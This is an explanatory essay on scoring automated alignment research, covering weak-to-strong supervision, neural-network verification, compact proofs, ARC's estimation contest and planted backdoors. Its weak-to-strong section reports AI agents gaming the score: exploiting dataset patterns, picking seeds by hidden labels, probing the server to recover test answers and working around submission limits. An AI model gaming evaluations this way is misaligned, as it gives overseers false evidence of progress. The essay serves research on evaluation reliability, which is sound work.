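The study answers part of the worry fairly well for searches of about 150 methods per failure. A search using several imperfect scores found methods that also worked on new items, larger models and open-ended audits, so the gains did not come only from luck or tricks for particular tests. The runs with one benchmark show that this wider success was not guaranteed. It seems to be largely due to the varied benchmarks and the gates, which people designed before the search began.

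In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper refers more cautiously to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". People chose those benchmarks, and fallible LLM judges grade many of them.

The tests also share their definitions of the target behavior. Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to probe the same mechanism as the optimized ones, and they wrote the Petri seeds to elicit the behavior those benchmarks measure. This was a sensible way to test whether a fix generalizes, but an error in the definition would pass through every stage. The successive tests narrowed the sampling gap but left much of the meaning gap. In the deception runs, for example, the behavior was lying under pressure, so a model could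 improve on every test and still mislead users in a way that none of them covers.

Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that their capability tests could miss damage to other skills. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that automated research can produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They restrict their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure.

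A search of FunSearch's size would be a much harder test. A million methods at 30 minutes each would take 500,000 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 GPUs, not counting evaluation. A large company could afford that. Luck would add nearly twice as much to the best score, and the agents would have far more chances to find a recipe that satisfies every benchmark and gate for the wrong reason. Developers would also be tempted to use the hidden tests and Petri more often, which would make those checks part of the search.

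The leaderboard audits suggest that much of this extra effort might be wasted. If audited safety levels off halfway up the leaderboard, new benchmarks or a different audit would probably help more than another 100,000 methods. Four data points for each of two failures are too few to show whether it levels off or would eventually fall, as it did in the reward-model experiments. To find out, researchers would have to keep auditing methods throughout a larger search without letting the agents see the audit results.

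## Performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong supervision

LLM judges graded much of the search over ten alignment failures because few such failures have known correct answers to grade against. Weak-to-strong supervision is an alignment problem that researchers can study with known answers. Developers expect to face this problem later. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether the code is safe, so the feedback they train the model on will contain mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed studying this with two current language models, a small one in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

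### How the score works

The experiment needs a task with known answers, such as deciding which of two chat replies is better. It then takes three training runs:

1. Train the weak model on correct labels and measure its accuracy. Have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Train the strong model on the weak model's labels. The result is the student.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. The result is the ceiling, which shows what the strong model can do with perfect supervision.

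The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test right and the ceiling gets 80%. A student at 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

A student can outperform its teacher because of what it learned in pretraining. A model that has read millions of arguments probably already has some notion of what makes a good one, so the weak labels only have to elicit it. Burns and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On a dataset used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to real alignment work, students usually recovered about 10%.

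Much of the performance gap remained because the student copied the teacher's errors. In the harder cases, the student's accuracy against the correct labels rose early in training and then fell as it learned those errors. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

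### A ratio with two measured ends

PGR is calculated from three measured accuracies, and it is unreliable when the weak model and the ceiling score close together. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a case where the weak model, Mistral-7B, scored 89.4% on a common-sense test and the ceiling, a Llama3-8B model trained on correct labels, scored 89.1%. A student that scored 88%, worse than both, would get a PGR of −1.4 / −0.3, or about 4.7. The paper treats PGR as invalid in such cases, but a program that didn't check for them would rank that student first.

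Even a normal gap magnifies errors. In the 60% and 80% example with 1,000 test questions, the random choice of questions gives a student at 70% accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, or 0.07 in PGR. The luckiest of 150 equally good students should then score about 0.19 above its true PGR. If the gap were 5 points instead of 20, the same luck would add about 0.77.

The weak and ceiling scores also depend on the test set. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared a 500-question math test with a 5,000-question one. The weak model scored 11.4% on the small test and 9.34% on the large one, and the ceiling scored 19.6% and 20.12%. A student that scored 16% on both would have a PGR of 0.56 on the first and 0.62 on the second. The paper treats the small test as reliable enough, which seems fair for comparing very different methods, but a search would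 often have to distinguish methods whose PGRs differ by less than 0.06.

PGR also depends on the choice of ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that first training the strong model on the chat data without labels improved both the student and the ceiling, so they used the higher ceiling to compute PGR. With the old ceiling, part of this general improvement would have counted as better use of the weak labels. When the "correct" labels are human opinions, a model may be able to exceed the ceiling. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on labels it generates itself, chosen so that each is predictable from the others. On a dataset of chat preferences, this method beat training on crowdworkers' labels, which would correspond to a PGR above 1.

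### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a search that used PGR as its evaluator. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base. They picked this pair partly because the gap between the two was large and partly because each training run took less than two hours. They built three testbeds, each with an ordinary test set and an out-of-distribution one from a different or harder source.

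| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a math solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, each in its own sandbox and with a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents could read one another's findings on a shared forum and copy one another's code. Wen and colleagues had removed all the training and test labels from the sandboxes. The agents could submit predictions without limit to a remote server, which returned the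 PGR.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model usage, or $22 per agent-hour. In a second run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that their result was almost three times the human baseline.

The comparison with the two researchers is loose, because they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and check every idea against the server. Still, the agents raised this score much further than a week of expert tuning had.

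### One of the methods

Wen and colleagues published outlines of five methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the weak teacher as an unreliable witness and works out how far to believe it on each example:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the two replies. The strength of its preference becomes a first guess.
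2. Estimate how often the teacher errs on examples of different kinds, for instance those where it was unsure or where the strong model's preference changed with the wording.
3. Combine the first guess with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the combined labels, use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 80% of such examples, the chance that A is better drops to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, and the label favours B. If the teacher is right on 55%, the chance only drops to 66%, and the label still favours A.

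This is a sensible statistical idea that a person could have had. The agents also tested which parts of their methods contributed. In the later stages, the methods stopped growing more complicated while PGR kept rising. Wen and colleagues say they checked and understood the methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

### How the agents got around the problem

Some of the agents' methods raised PGR without making better use of a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but write that none of them foresaw these tricks.

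The first kind exploited how the datasets were made. In the math data, the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one, so an agent could label solutions by popularity and ignore both models. In the coding data, several language models had written the solutions. An agent learned to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, then worked out which groups were more often correct.

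These tricks also worked on the out-of-distribution tests. Such tests can detect a method that relies on something specific to the training set, such as its subject matter. But the harder problems had the same patterns as the easier ones, presumably because both sets of solutions were produced in a similar way. A popularity rule works on competition problems as long as the models that wrote the solutions agree on the right answer more often than on any one wrong answer.

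In a different coding trick, agents wrote tests for the programs, ran them and used the results as labels. These labels were better than the teacher's and would be useful to a developer who wanted correct labels. But the trick was worthless as weak-to-strong research, because the high PGR came from running code, and weak-to-strong supervision matters only for work that can't be checked so easily.

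The second kind of trick exploited the server. In the extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model with the best PGR, and used it to train the next generation. Different seeds produce models of different quality, so part of the gain is real. But selecting by PGR relies on the hidden labels, which someone supervising a superhuman model would not have.

Burns and colleagues had already measured the effect of a milder leak of this kind. When they stopped training at the point where the student scored best on the correct labels, PGR on the language tasks was about 15 points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than when they chose the stopping point using the weak labels. They called using the correct labels this way "cheating" and did not count it as a method. They had also consulted the correct labels many times while developing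 their real methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until late in the project.

Agents also recovered some of the hidden test labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions. The score depends on each prediction, so these comparisons give information about individual answers. Agents did this for the few examples they were least sure of. On a 1,000-question test with a 20-point gap, five extra correct answers add only 0.025 to PGR, so this method alone could not have produced a large gain.

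Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, but Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At more practical limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. A FunSearch-style search needs a score for every candidate, so it could hardly run on ten submissions.

Other groups have seen agents treat hidden tests in the same way. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three experiments at the research organization Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which Claude agents had to teach a model invented concepts. One agent dismissed the public score as uninformative and optimized the held-out score directly. Another decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row. A reader of the post had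 limited Claude to 20 submissions on an image-processing task and told it that a separate, unseen test would decide the result, but the last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds.

According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries in the weak-to-strong study that had exploited loopholes. They had also chosen the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest of the three to exploit. If the chat test's gap and size were similar to those in the invented example above, luck in picking the best of 150 students would explain about 0.2 of PGR, while the agents led the researchers by 0.74. Luck cannot easily explain the rest, but repeated selection and retraining can inflate the score more than a single selection can, so the result needed a test on data that the search had not touched.

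### Transfer to new tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the chat methods to the math and coding tasks. They allowed new settings for each dataset but no changes to the methods.

| Method | Chat result | Math | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | among the highest | 0.75 | worse than no method |

The best method's gains clearly extended beyond the chat test set. Its PGR of 0.47 on code is still about double the best result the researchers had reached there by hand. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, and the strong model was much weaker at judging code than math. A search scored only on chat data could not have revealed this dependence. Retuning the settings also leaves some room for selection if it used the PGR on the new tasks.

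Wen and colleagues next tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of helpfulness comparisons. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They attributed the failure to the first step, in which the model answered A or B in a single token, because its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting the model reason first, might have worked, but they had not tried one.

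Accounts of this trial differ on which method it tested. According to Anthropic's summary, it was the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the best method had no significant effect in production. According to the study, it was the EM-based method, which scored 0.78 on the chat task. If so, the trial does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform. The trial's negative result is still the only evidence on a model people use.

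Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing the results on entirely new ones, much as the search over ten alignment failures did.

### The three gaps

On a fixed set of labels, the calculation gap in PGR is small. A program counts correct answers and does one division, and anyone with the labels can repeat the calculation. Wording can't make the program count a wrong answer as correct, which is an advantage over an LLM judge. But the score is only as good as its labels. Whether code works is a matter of fact, but labels for which of two chat replies is better are partly a matter of taste.

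The sampling gap was much larger in the 2026 study. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited queries turned the hidden test into a validation set, meaning data used to help choose a method. Only the two transfer tasks remained untouched, and they cover a single pair of small models. Anyone who wants a method for supervising future systems also cares about other pairs, including students thousands of times larger than the one the agents used.

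Burns and colleagues give two reasons why today's pairs of weak and strong models may be poor guides to future superhuman systems. First, a future model will probably have learned to predict people very well, so it may easily imitate its human supervisors, errors included. The strong models in these experiments had no special practice at imitating small language models, and larger students copied their teacher's errors less than smaller ones did. Second, today's models have read many human answers to tasks like those in the tests. Future models would have no such examples of superhuman knowledge, which could be harder to bring out. Both differences would make PGR look better now than it should. To check, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models and comparing the results.

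They also note that PGR doesn't measure how well a student holds up when another model trains against it. A student that judges chat replies nearly as well as the ceiling model could be used as a reward model, and would then be open to the same overoptimization as other reward models.

The largest part of the meaning gap is that PGR can't be computed for the problem it stands for. The formula needs correct labels to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. When people can't tell whether a model's code is safe, they don't have those labels. They could only take a method that scored well on tasks with known answers and trust it on the others, and the coding and production trials show how that can fail.

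Some scores need no correct labels, so they could still be computed where none exist. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for students that disagree with the teacher where it is wrong, and for students whose answers are consistent with one another. One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, ran an inner search on such a score. The method starts from contrast-consistent search, a label-free probing method, then adjusts the student to give confident answers that do not change when the two replies are swapped. As with contrast-consistent search, a student that always preferred the longer reply would get a perfect score. Training the student on weak labels first makes this less likely.

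*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this general type on datasets that had a prominent feature other than the truth, unbalanced training data, or questions with no answer the model could know. All the methods did worse when another feature was prominent, some did worse with unbalanced data, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several methods helped only partly. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealized datasets, and warns that without correct labels "failures could happen silently".

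## Certified bounds and proofs about models

A proof that covers every input in a stated set can rule out silent failures on the inputs in that set that nobody checked. Programs can already produce such proofs for some neural networks, and many of the proofs come with a number that a search could try to raise. These numbers are the closest equivalent in alignment research to the size of a cap set.

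### Interval bounds on two neurons

Most work on neural network verification concerns robustness. Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer, so researchers try to prove that no change within a set limit will do so. Testing can't prove this, because it can miss a change that works. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), using an image of an eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, never made the network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

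Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose a tiny network takes two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and approves a case if its output y is positive. Its two hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂ + 1

At the input (2, 1), y is 3, so the network approves. To check whether it would still approve if each measurement were off by up to ε, we compute the lowest and highest possible values at each step from those of the step before. Where a formula subtracts a quantity, the lowest result uses that quantity's highest value.

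| Quantity | At (2, 1) | Range for ε = 0.5 | Range for ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| h₁ | 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| y | 3 | 1 to 5 | −1 to 6 |

For ε = 0.5, y is at least 1, which proves that the network approves all the infinitely many inputs in the range. For ε = 1, the lower bound is −1, so the proof fails, although y never falls below 1. The bound is too low because the calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 3, and x₁ cannot be both.

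A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For ε = 1, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals it exactly. The straight line ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1) is never below h₂ in this range, so subtracting the line instead of h₂ gives a valid lower bound:

y ≥ ¼x₁ + 1¾x₂ + ¼.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5, so the network approves every input for ε = 1 too. Cutting the range of x₁ into four equal parts and applying the interval method to each also gives 0.5. The best current verifiers combine straight-line bounds with this kind of splitting.

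The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The interval method gives a lower bound of 3 − 4ε, so it certifies any ε below 0.75, while the true limit is 1.5.

### What a higher certified score means

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, so a sound verifier can't certify a radius larger than the true one. If a search raises the certified radius of the example network from 0.75 to 1.2, the gain is therefore real, however many bounds the search tried. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, already contains such a search. It can often choose among many valid straight lines for a neuron, and it adjusts their slopes to maximize the final bound. This optimization causes no Goodhart effect, because every line it may choose gives a true bound.

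Comparing different networks is harder. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change within a set radius alters the answer. Verifiers run out of time on some images, which then don't count as certified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two networks trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range.

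| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could be more robust. If every undecided image were safe, the totals would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one. A search for high certified accuracy will therefore favor networks that are easy to verify. This bias is acceptable for a developer who needs a guarantee, since she can rely only on what the verifier proves.

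Each certificate also covers every allowed change to only one image. Certified accuracy is an average over 10,000 test images, so a long search for higher scores would still need a check on held-out images.

Certified accuracy has improved slowly. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues raised it from 21.78% to 32.04% in 2018, and the best network that Ladner and colleagues list for that radius reaches 35.49%. That network's ordinary accuracy is only 57.19%, while networks trained without regard to robustness exceed 90%.

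### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP contest runs competing verifiers on the same problems. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 8 teams took part that year, on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which included these:

| Task | Parameters | Property to prove |
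| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise, given five measurements |
| Photo classification by a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Photo classification in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to all pixels |
| Photo classification by VGG-16 | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them |

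α,β-CROWN won. On the main benchmarks it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

VGG-16 is large, but it is a plain image network from 2014, and the contest included only 18 problems about it. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the contest had two or three layers. Qwen3-4B, the strong student in the weak-to-strong search, has about 50,000 times as many parameters as those transformers.

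Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. This suggests that AI agents can make real progress on a score backed by proofs, although the contest's own score is not quite exact.

The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to take on trust a claim that no counterexample exists. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that guessed "the property holds" would still gain points on average if fewer than one in 16 of its guesses were marked incorrect. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that the property holds when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", and SobolBox received credit for 204 of them. Eight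 of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which had one.

The remedy Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal is to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a search that writes its own verifiers could score well with a subtly unsound one.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually reason as though computers calculated with exact real numbers. Both the verifier and the network actually round at almost every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference:

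1. Take an image that the verifier certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random noise of about one part in five million to the pixels, staying within the allowed limit, until rounding inside the network tips the answer over.

The test used 64 images and five common ways of running the same network, which made 320 cases. In 82 of them, it found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled that out.

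An attacker has to look for such images on purpose, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong. But a search also tends to reach borderline cases, where the score can still rise. Jia and Rinard also designed a network to exploit rounding errors, and it fooled a second, more cautious verifier in all five of its configurations. A search over network designs could produce a similar network by accident.

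Certifying a slightly larger radius than needed is a tempting fix, but Jia and Rinard point out that it guarantees nothing, since a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. They discuss three sounder repairs:

- Directed rounding always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true value stays between them. The guarantee holds only for the particular way of running the network that the analysis assumed.
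- Exact arithmetic with fractions removes the error from the verifier, but the network would also have to run exactly, and it would probably be too slow.
- Quantized networks restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid of values. Rounding each result back to the grid removes the error entirely.

The 2026 contest ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software setup. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points, but it can't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

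### Compact proofs

Compact proofs put a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all its inputs, whereas robustness proofs cover small regions around particular inputs. The researcher uses an explanation of how the model works to make the proof short. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applies this method to small transformers that output the largest of several numbers.

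Suppose a model reads four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for a model with far more possible inputs. Suppose a researcher believes that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. She could write a program that examines the weights and checks, for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, that the larger one gets enough extra attention for the model to output it, whatever the other numbers are. When a check fails, the program counts every input it could affect as an error. If the program counts 1.5 million inputs as errors, it has proved that the accuracy is at least 91%.

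*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Someone has to prove once that the bound is valid for any weights. After that, a false explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it wrong. A computer can measure both the bound and the number of steps needed to reach it, so a search could look for explanations that give higher bounds in fewer steps.

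Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound could measure how faithful an explanation was, and found preliminary evidence that better understanding gives shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that use the method, and recommends it for judging any explanation of a model's mechanism.

The bound has no meaning gap as a measure of the model's accuracy, but it may have one as a measure of human understanding, because a search could find a short proof that people learn nothing from. Gross and colleagues say that even their own proofs gave no qualitatively new insights.

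The method has only worked on very simple models so far. The models Gross and colleagues used had one layer and no MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. They also could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. The main obstacle was the small, patternless errors left over once an explanation has accounted for most of a weight matrix. A worst-case proof has to assume that these errors all push in the same direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 could then add up to 1, although with random signs they would typically add up to about 0.1. With several layers, the worst case compounds until the bound is too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of requiring a strict proof.

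### Estimating behavior from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, is pursuing estimates of this kind. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling easily misses rare behavior. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

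A single ReLU neuron illustrates how to estimate an average output without sampling. Suppose it computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also normal, with a standard deviation of 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Averaging over 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

In deeper layers, the inputs to each neuron are no longer exactly normal. ARC's algorithm passes an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer and corrects for the most important departures from normality. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, for networks with random weights, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across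 amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. It could also sometimes estimate, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times too small for comparable sampling to detect.

These estimates have no guarantee, so the evidence for them comes from comparing them with brute force. This comparison makes a good evaluator because a program can generate as many new random networks as it needs, run each on a very large sample of inputs to get a reference value, and measure the estimate's error. The reference value has a small error of its own, which more computing can reduce.

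ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, turned this into a public challenge in 2026 with a prize pool of $100,000. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by a factor that rewards using less of the computing budget. Entrants may use LLMs freely, and AIcrowd describes the contest as partly a test of how far "hill-climbing on a clear metric" can go in research. To prevent overfitting, the final ranking uses networks that nobody could have seen. AIcrowd also warns that entrants could hack the tool that counts operations, for example by changing the counts in memory, and that doing so would disqualify them.

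The first phase closed in the summer. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with LLM help, the organizers removed two leading entries from the public leaderboard whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. Nobody has said publicly how those entries worked.

The other problem is that entrants improved the score without using the kind of method ARC wanted, which predicts a network's behavior from its weights. AIcrowd expected the best entries to avoid sampling, but the strongest published entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs, which cover the range of possible inputs more evenly than random ones. One team entered both kinds of method. Its entry based mainly on spaced inputs scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times better than the 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ of its entry that worked from the weights.

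The spaced-input methods are more accurate for the budget, so the score measured what it was meant to measure. But ARC wants methods that would still work when the behavior is too rare to sample, and the score doesn't test for that. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore set aside prizes that human judges award at ARC's discretion, and say that ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, tuned constants or opaque LLM-written code.

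ARC's current algorithm doesn't track the structure that training builds into a network's weights, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder to handle than random ones. Hilton's group has tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in trained language models, but only in models with one to four layers.

### Theorems checked in Lean

A search could also look for formal proofs of general theorems about models or the software around them. If the researcher fixes the statement in advance, acceptance by Lean is close to an exact check. Lean only passes or fails a proof, but a statement that includes a number can provide a graded score. For example, a search could try to prove that a network's certified radius is at least r for increasing values of r. Lean could also check that the verifier program in a compact proof is sound, so researchers would no longer have to take its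 soundness on trust.

As with the spacecraft proofs, Lean can't check whether the statement is the one the researcher wanted. Suppose she wants to prove that a filter never lets a model send a password out of its sandbox, and she defines a leak as a message that contains the password. Lean would accept a correct proof, yet the model could send the password backwards or one letter at a time. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, a theorem about models that never make mistakes doesn't apply to any real model.

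A search that generates both the statements and the proofs will tend to find such cases, because they are the easiest to prove. So the researcher has to write, or at least read, each statement herself, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

### Properties that nobody can write down

The guarantees in this section weaken quickly as models grow. Gowal and colleagues' largest network, trained on shrunken photos in 1,000 classes, had a certified accuracy of 6.13% at a radius of 1/255, which is better than the 0.1% of random guessing but too low to be useful. Better algorithms and more computing may improve such figures, and Vibecheck suggests that AI agents could speed this up.

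Certified bounds still require a formula for the property being checked. The verifier in Gowal and colleagues' paper needs a set of inputs and an inequality that the outputs must satisfy, such as "the score for 'eight' stays above every other score". Nobody has written such an inequality for "the model does not deceive the user", so developers still rely on measures without certificates, such as jailbreak rates.

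One benchmark in the 2026 contest, safeNLP, shows how far verifiers can currently go with language. Some of its sentences ask whether the user is talking to a robot, a question that chatbots should answer honestly. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. Each sentence also has many generated rewordings, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains their lists of numbers. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's new wording could fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

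A developer could instead let a trained classifier define harm and try to prove that no input in some set makes the model produce a reply that the classifier flags. The classifier's mistakes would then carry over to the proof, just as a judge's mistakes carry over to a jailbreak rate. ARC's plan is to attach a "catastrophe detector" to the model and estimate how often the detector would fire. Even a perfect estimate would also depend on the detector being right about behavior that nobody has yet seen.

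## Models with planted answers

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer to most questions that alignment researchers ask, such as which computations it performs or whether it has a hidden goal. Researchers can instead train a known circuit, trigger or objective into a model and score a method on whether it recovers what they planted, much as SynthSAEBench does with artificial activations. This requires a way to train the property in but, unlike a proof about a model, no formula for it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown.

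| What researchers plant | What a method has to find | Usual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A circuit | The connections that carry out a computation | AUROC over connections |
| A backdoor | The inputs that set it off, or the trigger itself | AUROC, or the rank of the true trigger |
| A hidden behavior | A description of it | Share of audits that name it |

### Transformers with known circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. One program in the paper computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx" it should give 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled model, one block marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler puts each step in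 a particular place, so anyone can look up the true circuit.

Compiled models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more ordinary transformers to use known circuits by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the transformer reads "xacx", but its letter-marking block is given the activations it would have had on "aaaa". With the same swap, the program outputs 0 at every position, so training pushes the transformer to do the same. Training also swaps activations outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the output. An older version of the technique lacked this step, and parts outside the supposed circuit still affected the output, which would have made the label wrong.

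The collection has 86 of these models, and training one usually took 1 to 8 hours on a single GPU. A search could therefore train new test models with fairly little compute.

### Scoring a recovered circuit

Circuit-discovery methods treat a transformer as a graph in which each edge carries one part's output to another part. Suppose the graph has 100 edges, four of which make up the planted circuit, and a method returns five edges, three of them correct. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for rare lies, since this method scores 97% and a method that returned no edges would score 96%.

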